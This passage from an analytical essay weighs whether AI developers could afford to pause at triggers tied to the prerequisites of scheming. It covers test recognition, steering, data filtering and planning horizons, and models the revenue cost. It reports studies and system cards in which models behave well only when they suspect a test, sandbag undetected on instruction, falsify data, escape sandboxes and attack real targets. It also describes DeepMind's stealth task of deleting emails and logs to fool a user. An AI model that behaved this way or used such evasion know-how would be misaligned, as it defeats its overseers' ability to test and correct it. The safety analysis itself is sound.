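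Filtering barely lowered scores on standard tests. After further training as assistants, the ordinary model averaged 0.49 across seven benchmarks and the filtered one 0.48. However, these models were too small for the long jobs that customers pay agents to do. The filter also left basic knowledge of AI in place, and the scenarios measured which action a model picked, not whether it could recognise a test. The experiment shows that a developer can remove most discussion of AI from a small model's training data with little loss of performance, but it does not show that this removes the awareness that scheming requires.

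Tice and colleagues found that it worked better to keep the AI documents and add synthetic ones about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training data, and the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent. Many of them describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A developer who wants its models to have better motives may therefore do best by teaching them more about scheming rather than withholding the subject. The researchers still see a case for removing certain details, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning.

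Narrow filtering has been tested on other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens from the training data. For the same loss of medical skill, this did less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents. The method became more effective as models grew, and the largest filtered models needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn the same amount of medicine. Anthropic got a smaller effect when it filtered data about weapons. Its model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on standard tests of knowledge, code and prose.

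Text about medicine or weapons is easier to identify than text that teaches a model about its own situation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered text about biological threats out of training data, could search for words such as "pathogen" and pass the documents containing them to a classifier that judged their content. But a model can learn to recognize that it is probably being tested by training on documents that never mention AI, such as school exams written in the same artificial style as the model's tests.

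### What a model can infer or look up

Carlsmith's main argument against relying on a model's ignorance is that sophisticated models can work out what their developers try to hide. He adds that a model may need very little information about its own situation to scheme. It need not know which server it runs on or the details of its reward. It could decide that performing well now and learning more later will probably serve its goals better, whoever it is and whatever the year. If he is right, a filter would have to remove almost everything that points to training.

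The medical result is some evidence against the first part of this argument, because the larger models did not make up for the missing text by inference. But they were tested on specialist facts, and nobody can deduce the correct dose of a drug from first principles. It is much easier to infer that someone might be checking one's work.

Filtering the training data also doesn't stop an agent with internet access from looking up what was left out. The proposal to teach a model that it is human also conflicts with giving it the most useful self-knowledge. A developer cannot maintain that story while telling the agent, after every tool call, how much room remains in its context window.

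A developer could block certain pages, or sell an agent that works only on a customer's own files. The second restriction might suit some coding work, but it would rule out most research tasks and many errands. Internet access is therefore the clearest case of customers paying for something that also supplies the dangerous knowledge.

### Suppressing recognition of tests

Evaluators can also leave the knowledge in place and interfere with its use. One way is steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, to push its output in one direction. If evaluators use steering only during safety tests, to make the model less likely to recognise them as tests, the product that customers use stays the same, so the method would not reduce sales.

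In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau looked for such a pattern in six openly available models. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, one describing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The resulting pattern helped to separate benchmark questions from real conversations in every model. At the best layer (one stage in the model's processing), using the pattern to pick the benchmark question from a random pair containing one of each gave the right answer more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chat in subject and style, so the pattern may partly reflect style.

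The pattern hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. A developer who trained a model to stop mentioning tests would therefore have little reason to think it had stopped detecting them. Steering three of the models towards the "evaluator" side made them mention tests more often, but steering the other way did not consistently reduce the mentions, which were already rare. Strong steering also damaged the output, and one model sometimes returned nothing.

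Even a successful reduction in evaluation awareness might miss the dangerous part. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) separated cases where Qwen3-32B wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from cases where it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the instruction-following cases. Steering can lower the total number of mentions without lowering those about boundaries, so a drop in the total is a poor measure of safety.

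*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to check whether two models were hiding a preference for their own survival. Suppressing their awareness of being tested did not raise either model's self-preservation score, which counts against the idea that they were hiding it. Increasing that awareness in one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, lowered its score from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. That model apparently behaves better when made aware of a test, but it was not doing this without steering.

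A more permanent method is to retrain the model so that the parts that drive its decisions carry less information about whether it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) reports that this disrupted some test-dependent behaviour. The effect varied between model families, and stronger suppression did not always work better. A developer could not yet promise customers or regulators that such retraining had removed the ability.

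### Whether awareness comes with general skill

If models learn to recognise tests as a by-product of general skill, each more capable product will be better at it. The early evidence for this was mixed. *Me, Myself, and AI*, the paper that introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, found that general knowledge only partly predicted a model's score. Chat models scored higher than their base models but did no better on general knowledge, so training a model to be an assistant apparently adds situational awareness.

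Later studies used model size as a rough stand-in for skill. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a power law across four model families, meaning that a model's internal signal that it is being tested grows in proportion to its size raised to a fixed power. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested the claim again with more sizes from each family. Using more sizes can show whether each family follows its own trend, which a single curve through a few models from several families can hide.

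The strongest evidence that evaluation awareness is not a single ability comes from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which compares 37 models. If tests of evaluation awareness all measured the same thing, models that did well on one should do well on the others. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was significant, and model size did not explain it. Models that were good at spotting tests when asked were no more likely to have a strong internal signal. A developer might therefore be able to remove one component and keep the rest, but a low score on one measure gives little assurance about the others.

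OpenAI's study is the best evidence for the by-product view because it followed a model, an early version of o3, during training. The company was training the model to be more capable and had not begun safety training. On tests of alignment, the share of responses in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although it had not trained on such tests. Broader reasoning about scoring and oversight also increased on hard engineering tasks. The change appeared even in a scenario where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain it.

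Schoen and Nitishinskaya think intensive training of capable models might generally select for this kind of reasoning because it helps a model earn high reward. Later alignment training barely reduced it in the impossible programming task, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. It fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent in a scenario about falsifying records, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had changed its reasons for behaving well or had learned not to write them down.

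These results show that the reasoning is rewarded in training, but they don't show that customers will pay for it. A developer might be able to get the skill with less of the by-product by designing training tasks whose scorers are harder to guess. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives some reason for hope. One speaker traced the evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly to alignment training, unlike that in the OpenAI model. Awareness that comes from unrealistic alignment exercises should be easier to remove than awareness that comes from learning to solve hard problems.

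To test this directly, researchers would need to train two models of commercial size, one normally and the other with filtered data and redesigned training tasks. They would give both web access, then compare how much paid work each could do and how well each could tell tests from real jobs. If the second model could do nearly as much paid work but stayed poor at recognising tests, a pause triggered by test recognition would be commercially feasible. The commercial objection would stand if the model became as good as the first at recognising tests while learning to do the work.

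### Planning without an agent

Planning is harder to separate, because customers pay for it directly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose doing without agents for much of what people want from AI. In their "Scientist AI", one component would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions. A drug company could ask how likely a compound was to work, and its scientists would decide what to do next.

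The best commercial argument for the proposal is that many valuable questions need only a reliable answer. A system trained to give honest probabilities might be worth more to a laboratory than an agent trained to please its user. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail. An ordinary agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the combined system would block the action if the estimate was too high. Customers could then keep their agents, but those agents would still have the prerequisites of scheming, so a pause at those prerequisites would still apply to them.

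The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only advise will lose to systems that act. One reason is that tools are slower, because a person has to read their advice and carry it out. His stronger argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions, because they can choose what to compute, which data to collect and which experiment to run. For example, users of the web-research agents that Liu and colleagues studied wanted only an answer, but the agents had to decide which searches to make to find it.

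However, choosing the next search takes a few minutes of planning within one question and does not require an agent that runs a business for months. Gwern's argument shows that a pure question-answering system would be at a disadvantage, but it leaves open how much long, unsupervised planning a competitive system would need. The Scientist AI has a different weakness, which is that a customer could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action was most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out that action automatically. The customer would have a financial reason to do this whenever the human step was slow.

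A fair trial would give agents and advisory systems the same data and computing budget, assign them paid work of increasing length, and count the cost of human labour as well as of running the models. If Gwern is right, the agents' advantage will grow as jobs get longer and people become the bottleneck. Bengio's proposal would be commercially plausible if an advisory system with human staff nearly matched agents on the work that brings in most of the revenue, or if agents made enough expensive mistakes to cancel their advantage.

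## When such a trigger would have fired, and what stopping would have cost

Until someone runs such trials, a trigger has to work on models as developers build them. Tests since 2025 show roughly when it would have fired. Anthropic's filings for a stock-market listing make it possible to estimate what stopping would have cost.

### The tests that models failed in 2025

In 2025 Phuong and others at Google DeepMind built tests for two capabilities that they thought a model would need to scheme successfully. Five tasks test stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. The model has an ordinary job and a forbidden side task, and it must complete both without anyone noticing the side task. In one task it works as a personal assistant and has to make its user miss an important meeting, knowing that the user may read a log of its actions. It has to read the email about the meeting,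 reply to it, delete it, and remove the evidence from the log.

Eleven more tasks test situational awareness. They check whether a model understands its own set-up well enough to change it, for example by removing a limit on how much text it can produce. Nobody tells the model to do this, so it has to notice that the limit stands in its way.

The researchers tested leading models of May 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most capable models passed two of the five stealth tasks and two of the eleven awareness tasks. In the missed-meeting task, models read the email and sometimes deleted it but almost never took the other steps. Human participants always completed the first three steps.

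These failures support an inability argument, a safety case that a model could not do severe harm by scheming even if its goals were bad. The argument assumes that developers check a model's work about as thoroughly as companies check their employees' work, through code review and security monitoring. The researchers expected later models to do better, so the argument would hold only for a limited time. It still held in May 2025, so these tests would not have triggered a prerequisite-based pause.

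### How often newer models suspect a test

Much of the evidence on newer models concerns evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, spent three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report that accompanied the model, gives the results. At a high effort setting, Astra's written reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent.

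The rate was much lower on more ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had Astra produce the next turn in each, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of these runs, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models, was 0.76 percent. The simulation was fairly realistic, since a model that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart.

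Anthropic measures something different. In its automated audit, an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The figures come second-hand from cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong:

| Model | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
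|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages are not comparable with Apollo's, which count written remarks. cheema also complains that Anthropic's wording leaves the true prevalence unclear. But the trend is the same at both companies. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced them more than any other recent Claude model.

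Apollo's figures allow a rough check on the trigger that Raman and colleagues proposed at Berkeley, which fires when a model can tell tests from real use with a probability of 60 percent. On an equal mix of tests and real jobs, a model's accuracy is:

½ × [P(suspects a test, given a test) + P(suspects nothing, given a real job)]

Astra suspected a test in 41.1 percent of tests, so it would reach 60 percent accuracy if it suspected one in no more than about 21 percent of real jobs. Its rate in the simulated Codex work was less than half that limit, so the trigger would probably have fired. GPT-5.5 would also have set it off if it had suspected a test in fewer than about 8 percent of real jobs. These figures are approximate, because Apollo designed its six environments to provoke deception, and they may be easier to recognise than other tests. A model may also have recognised a test without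 writing anything about it.

### What recognition does to a test result

The Berkeley proposal makes an exception for a model with strong evidence that its goals are sound. In a simulated research job, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given the high awareness and the short testing period.

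OpenAI suggests treating such results like those of a contaminated test, where the model saw the questions during training. The model may still have the ability being tested, but its score is no longer good evidence of that.

Apollo's caution does not mean that Astra's improvement was illusory. If Astra had a true falsification rate of 36 percent, like its predecessor, and behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise more than 99 percent of the runs as tests to bring the observed rate down to 0.17 percent. It wrote about being tested in at most about half of Apollo's samples, so the awareness it expressed in writing does not explain the drop alone, unless this task was far more obviously a test than the others. OpenAI ran a similar check on the simulated Codex work. Astra had 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57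 percent fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test.

Both calculations depend on the models writing down what they recognise. The same system card reports that Astra could control the content of its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and that it included less incriminating information there. If this trend continues, measured awareness could fall while real awareness rises.

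Capability tests have a related problem, because a model's score reflects its ability only if the model tries. When researchers instructed Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors catching it. This isn't evidence that Astra holds back unprompted, but it means a developer could no longer treat a score below the threshold as proof that the model lacked the capability.

Bad results also become ambiguous. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by inserting malicious code into open-source software. When an instruction ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra did this in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If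 it attacked only because it had correctly judged the targets to be fake, the exercise reveals less about what it would do to real ones. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores yet on the automated audit. In that same audit, awareness of a test shaped choices in 36 percent of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on its models' behaviour, so readers cannot correct the scores for it.

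In another test, Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a sealed environment that it had deliberately weakened. Most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2, the newest model, in 3.1 percent. The output of Mythos 5.2 also expressed the most suspicion. Its training may have made it more careful, or it may have become better at recognizing a trap, but these figures alone cannot show which.

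### Triggers at 1, 4, 8 and 16 hours

A trigger based on planning would have been easier to date. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates time horizons by giving models tasks that skilled people have been timed completing. The table below lists the first model in METR's figures that would have triggered a pause if a developer had promised to pause at a horizon of 1, 4, 8 or 16 hours. The first two values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and the others from its later measurements.

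| Trigger | First model to reach it | Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | February 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 (5 hours 20 minutes) | November 2025 | $6.9 billion |
| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) | February 2026 | $18.9 billion |
| 16 hours | Claude Mythos Preview (at least 16 hours) | March 2026 | $18.9 billion |

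By the third quarter of 2026 the last figure had reached $67.8 billion, about 45 times its level when the one-hour trigger would have fired.

The revenue column is calculated from filed accounts. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, left its run-rate figure blank. Quarterly revenue multiplied by four is a reasonable substitute. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025, including $1.16 billion in the first half, and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that second-quarter revenue grew by 1,368 percent in a year, so the first two quarters of 2025 can be calculated separately. The November figure is twice the revenue for the second half of 2025 and is probably too low for that month, since sales were rising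 fast. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which covers an amended filing, reports revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third.

The horizons are less certain than the accounts. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. A cut of that size would leave Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 16 minutes, still past the trigger. Any reduction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would put it below the one-hour trigger, and a later model would be the first to reach it. METR also warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Mythos Preview is therefore at the limit of the reliable range, and a developer that promised today to pause at 32 hours would have no dependable way to check whether a model had reached that point.

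When a trigger fires also depends on who can see the evaluation results. METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March but did not add it to its public chart until 8 May. Someone relying on the chart would have seen the 16-hour trigger fire in the second quarter, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was already $46.2 billion.

A low planning threshold can easily produce a false alarm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have set off the one-hour trigger, but three months later it was among the models that failed most of DeepMind's tasks. A pause at that point would have stopped a model that, by the best available test, could not scheme well enough to do severe harm. Raising the threshold would not have delayed a pause by much, however, since the four-hour and eight-hour triggers would have fired less than three months apart.

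Horizons and revenue rose together, but this does not show that longer horizons caused the revenue growth. Anthropic also gained computing capacity, new products and a larger sales operation over the same period. Revenue growth could also have led to longer horizons, since revenue funds the computing power used to train better models. The relationship was not steady either. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47 percent from the second to the third, although the company released several more capable models that quarter.

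### The revenue a pause would forgo

A simple formula gives a sense of the cost. Let R be the run rate when the pause begins, g the monthly growth rate, t the length of the pause in months, and a the share of growth that depends on new models. Without a pause, the run rate would grow to Re^(gt). With one, only the remaining share of growth continues, so the run rate reaches Re^((1−a)gt). The gap at the end of the pause is:

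R(e^(gt) − e^((1−a)gt))

For Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, R is about $67.8 billion. Growth of 47 percent over the quarter corresponds to a continuous monthly rate of 0.128. Nobody outside the company knows a, so the table uses values of 0.25 and 0.75. The results are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Length of pause | Run-rate gap if a = 0.25 | Run-rate gap if a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (1.4 months) | $3.6 billion | $10.2 billion |
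| Six months | $25.5 billion | $64.0 billion |

These figures are differences in the annual pace of sales when the pause ends. The revenue lost during the pause is much smaller, because the gap starts at zero and widens. Added up month by month, it comes to $0.2 billion to $0.6 billion for a six-week pause and $5.2 billion to $13.6 billion for a six-month pause.

The result is sensitive to the growth rate. If revenue grew at half the monthly rate, the run-rate gap after six months would be $9.1 billion or $24.9 billion. A lower rate may well be the better guess. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes Anthropic telling investors that it does not expect revenue to keep growing "at comparable rates".

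The evidence on the value of a is mixed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models, according to Financial Express, which suggests that a is high. But companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of the size of the effect. Kahawatungu reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Some of them were probably still giving more of their staff access to tools they already had, which would continue during a pause. Others may have spent more only because each new model could do more of their work.

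The third quarter offers the closest evidence of what stopping would have cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown in revenue growth partly to customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and to competition from rivals such as OpenAI, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. If he is right, a developer grows more slowly when its models fall behind. Yet revenue still rose by almost half in what he considers a bad quarter. A better estimate would require a long period in which Anthropic released nothing, and there was none in 2026.

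### What the formula leaves out

The best argument that a pause is affordable is that existing models would continue to sell, as the formula assumes. Even if all growth depended on new models, the formula would still put Anthropic's run rate at $67.8 billion during a pause. The assumption is less plausible at lower thresholds. Halting releases at the one-hour trigger would have left the company selling Claude 3.5 Sonnet while its rivals improved.

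Customers might also leave, which would lower the run rate during the pause. Anthropic charges mainly by use, so many of them could move work to a competitor at short notice. According to Financial Express, the five largest customers provide about a quarter of revenue, or 5 percent each on average. Losing an average one of these five would cut the run rate by about $3.4 billion, nearly as much as the gap after six weeks at the lower value of a. Some customers who left would not come back because they would have rebuilt their software around another company's model.

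The two six-month examples also leave out computing capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes an agreement with SpaceXAI that will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which the company expects in December 2026. Six months of that capacity costs $18.6 billion, more than the revenue lost in either example. A halt in training could leave part of it idle. But Anthropic would owe the money with or without a pause, so adding the full bill to the lost revenue would overstate the cost of pausing. The company could also use the idle machines to serve customers on its existing models, as long as demand held up.

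The larger difficulty is that these contracts depend on growth. Financial Express puts Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion as of 30 September, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, although the payments are spread over many years. A short pause would not by itself endanger the company, which had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's calculation. Investors and suppliers would worry more about a pause that lowered their expectations of growth for years to come.

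Halting internal use would slow research and development before it affected sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR report from November which estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At 1.9, six months of work without AI would achieve what takes about 3.2 months with it, a delay of 2.8 months. At 3, the delay would be four months. These delays are upper limits, because engineers could usually fall back on an older model. The estimate is contested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the pace of development, but Mowshowitz thinks the company should have judged that its models had crossed the next threshold for automated research.

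This delay matters to Anthropic because of its business plan. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by having AI systems improve their own successors. He also reads it as a commitment to use outside evaluators, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

A developer that paused might also lose researchers to companies still training new models, though there is no good public figure for this. However, the formula may overstate the loss from a pause because it treats lost growth as permanent. If a developer halted only the release of a finished model, customers who had been waiting for it could make up much of the lost growth in the weeks after it went on sale.

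### Why the pause has no natural end

The calculation needs a value for t, and a prerequisite-based pause does not provide one. By contrast, a pause over cyber or weapons capabilities can end once safeguards keep users from misusing those capabilities. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model. Fable has classifiers (automatic filters) that block exploit writing and most biology research, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

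No similar filter exists for the prerequisites of scheming, because customers' own tasks depend on them. Safety training would not end the pause either. If a developer stopped when a model reached a 12-hour horizon and then spent six months improving its behaviour, the model would still have a 12-hour horizon and would fail the same test. The developer could pass it only by making the model less capable or raising the threshold.

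A developer could argue that it may resume once its monitoring can catch a scheming model in the act, whatever the model's goals. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, inside the company and among customers, and can stop internal tasks that look dangerous. But the company found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models. It expects that similar declines in ease of monitoring in future generations would soon make it significantly less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. A condition for ending the pause that relies on monitoring could therefore become harder to meet with each new model.

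The alternative is a separate test of alignment. It might measure evaluation invariance, which Cheema describes as a model behaving the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it. Researchers would vary that belief and compare the rates of misbehaviour. The developer could state in advance that it would resume development if the model behaved well in both conditions.

This would be a real improvement on counting how often models mention tests, but it isn't available yet. In their steering experiments, Heidari and colleagues could not reliably reduce a model's mentions of tests, let alone its underlying belief that it was being tested. The result would also cover only the situations researchers thought to try, so a model waiting for an opportunity that no test contained would pass.

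Developers currently rely on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because uncertainty had grown after the company and others disclosed incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later the rating for Opus 5.5 was still "low", despite that model's record scores on the automated audit. A developer that promised to resume when the rating returned to "very low" could not give a date, because no test exists that a model could pass to restore that rating.

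An open-ended pause is also harder for a company to budget for, because losses grow faster than the length of the pause. A six-month pause is a little over four times as long as a six-week one, but in the example above the company would lose about 25 times as much revenue.

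## Whether a developer would keep a promise to stop

When a developer promises to pause, the model that will set off the trigger does not yet exist. By the time the trigger fires, the developer has paid for the training, signed contracts for computing capacity and told investors what to expect. It may have made the promise sincerely and still find that continuing suits it better than pausing.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two ways such promises fail. The paper is about states, particularly whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but both problems also apply to companies. In a "power shift", the promiser's position changes so much that a penalty which once looked large no longer matters. A penalty of $1 billion would have equalled about eight months of Anthropic's revenue at its pace in early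 2025, but less than a week's by the third quarter of 2026. In a "type shift", the promiser's aims change, or different people take over the decision. Karnofsky, who argued for the policy that replaced Anthropic's pledge to pause, was not at the company when it made the original commitments, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

People may also disagree about what the promise was. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. A commenter on its LessWrong copy pointed to his 2024 wording, under which a developer would delay if it needed time to put mitigations in place. The commenter thought it would be odd to read that as including "unless rivals are not delaying too".

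### A condition for stopping

A simple inequality shows what a promise to pause has to overcome. It is a simplification introduced here, not a result from the literature. A self-interested developer stops only if:

q × s × D > C

- q is the chance that a model with the prerequisites causes a disaster.
- s is the share of that risk that the developer's own pause removes while its rivals continue.
- D is the developer's loss from the disaster.
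- C is the cost of stopping.

The left side is the loss the developer can expect to avoid by stopping. The inequality assumes the developer is risk-neutral and leaves out any penalty for breaking its word.

D is smaller than the harm to society, because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Customers do not make the developer bear the rest of the harm either. A column in The New Indian Express points out that when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers in the summer of 2026, the victims were third parties, so no customer's choice reflected the harm.

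The value of s depends on what rivals do. If they are training similar models, one developer's pause removes only the risk from its own models. Safety research done during the pause could raise s if others adopt the results. But s could be negative if customers and influence move to less careful companies. Anthropic took roughly this position when it changed its pledge. In its policy document, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it warned that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. A developer that believes this will not stop, no matter how large q and D are.

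### Why early triggers are harder to keep

Acting before a model misbehaves means acting on weaker evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 commercial models, of which 50 are schemers. All 50 have the prerequisites for deception, but so do 800 of the 950 harmless models, because customers pay for the same capabilities. If a developer's model sets off the trigger, the chance that it is a schemer is 50 in 850, or about 6 percent, up from 5 percent before the test.

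Now suppose the trigger is a confirmed attempt at sabotage, and it catches 10 of the 50 schemers along with 2 harmless models that misunderstood their instructions. A model caught this way has an 83 percent chance of being a schemer, and few boards would ignore that. But the other 40 schemers never set off the trigger. These numbers are invented, but the conflict does not depend on them. An early trigger fires in time but gives the developer little reason to stop, and the late trigger that would give a strong reason may never fire.

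A model that reaches an early threshold is also likely to be less capable, and so less able to do serious damage if it schemes, which lowers q further.

The cost of stopping does not fall to match. An early pause would have been cheaper in dollars, since Anthropic sold far less in February 2025 than in 2026, but the company was also worth far less, so D was smaller too. Dividing both sides of the condition by D gives q × s > C/D, so the developer compares the risk it removes with the fraction of its value it gives up. An early threshold does not in itself make that fraction smaller. It may be larger, because a developer that stops earlier has to wait longer for a reliable test of motives, and the cost of a pause rises faster than its length.

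### How far apart the estimates are

Carlsmith's estimate of about 25 percent in *Scheming AIs* suits the condition fairly well, because it assumes a model that already has situational awareness. But it is the probability of scheming, so the probability of a disaster is that figure multiplied by the chance that a scheming model causes one. Carlsmith also thinks developers might reduce the risk in fairly simple ways, such as training on shorter tasks, though this would be unpopular with customers who pay for long ones.

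A sceptical argument puts the probability of deceptive alignment below 1 percent for transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) built by default methods. It depends on the order in which a model acquires its traits:

1. Before a model learns to act as an assistant, it learns to predict text. This rewards getting the next word right and gives no reward for sacrificing that word to a distant goal.
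2. The same text teaches the model what following instructions and behaving ethically mean. Later training can therefore direct the model towards these ideas before it has long-term goals of its own.
3. If the model picks up a slightly wrong goal at this stage, it has no reason to hide it. It makes visible mistakes, and training corrects them.
4. Long-term goals come last, because developers start with short tasks and cannot easily reward a model for results that arrive after training has moved on.

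The main disagreement is over the last step. According to the sceptical argument, training has to add concern for the distant future. Carlsmith suspects that goals may not come with time limits by default, in which case training would have to add them. He agrees that training would penalise a model whenever it gave up reward now for a benefit later. But this pressure disappears once the model understands that scoring well now serves its later goals.

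Later evidence bears on only some of the prerequisites of deception. OpenAI's study of o3 showed that reasoning about tests can increase during capability training, and developers now train agents for tasks that last many hours. But neither shows that a model has goals that outlast its training.

The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the sceptical one covers all transformative AI built by default methods, whether or not it has the prerequisites. If half of such systems had the prerequisites and all the schemers came from that half, a 1 percent chance of scheming overall would become 2 percent for a model that set off the trigger, which would close very little of the gap between the figures.

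### The condition at 25 percent and at 1 percent

To apply the condition, suppose that a scheming model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and that the developer's pause removes a quarter of that risk. Both figures are invented. Suppose also that a disaster would destroy the whole company. The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing is expected to value it at more than $2 trillion, so let D be $2 trillion. Let C be $10 billion, which is within the range of revenue that a six-month pause would cost the company.

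| Chance of scheming | q | Expected loss avoided | Cost of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5% | $12.5 billion | $10 billion | Stop |
| 1% | 0.1% | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | Carry on |

The decision to stop at 25 percent is fragile. The developer would carry on if the pause removed less than a fifth of the risk, or if it expected the pause to last a year, because the same revenue formula makes a year about six times as expensive as six months. The decision to carry on at 1 percent is much more robust, because even a pause that removed all of the risk would avoid an expected loss of only $2 billion.

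A developer can therefore accept Carlsmith's estimate for scheming and still break its promise, because it expects the pause to be long or doubts that stopping alone would help. Experts also disagree so widely about q that a developer wanting to continue can choose a low estimate without obvious bad faith.

### When a rival faces the same choice

So far the rival has carried on, but it may be watching what the first developer does. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a careful and an accelerated pace. The model can also describe two companies.

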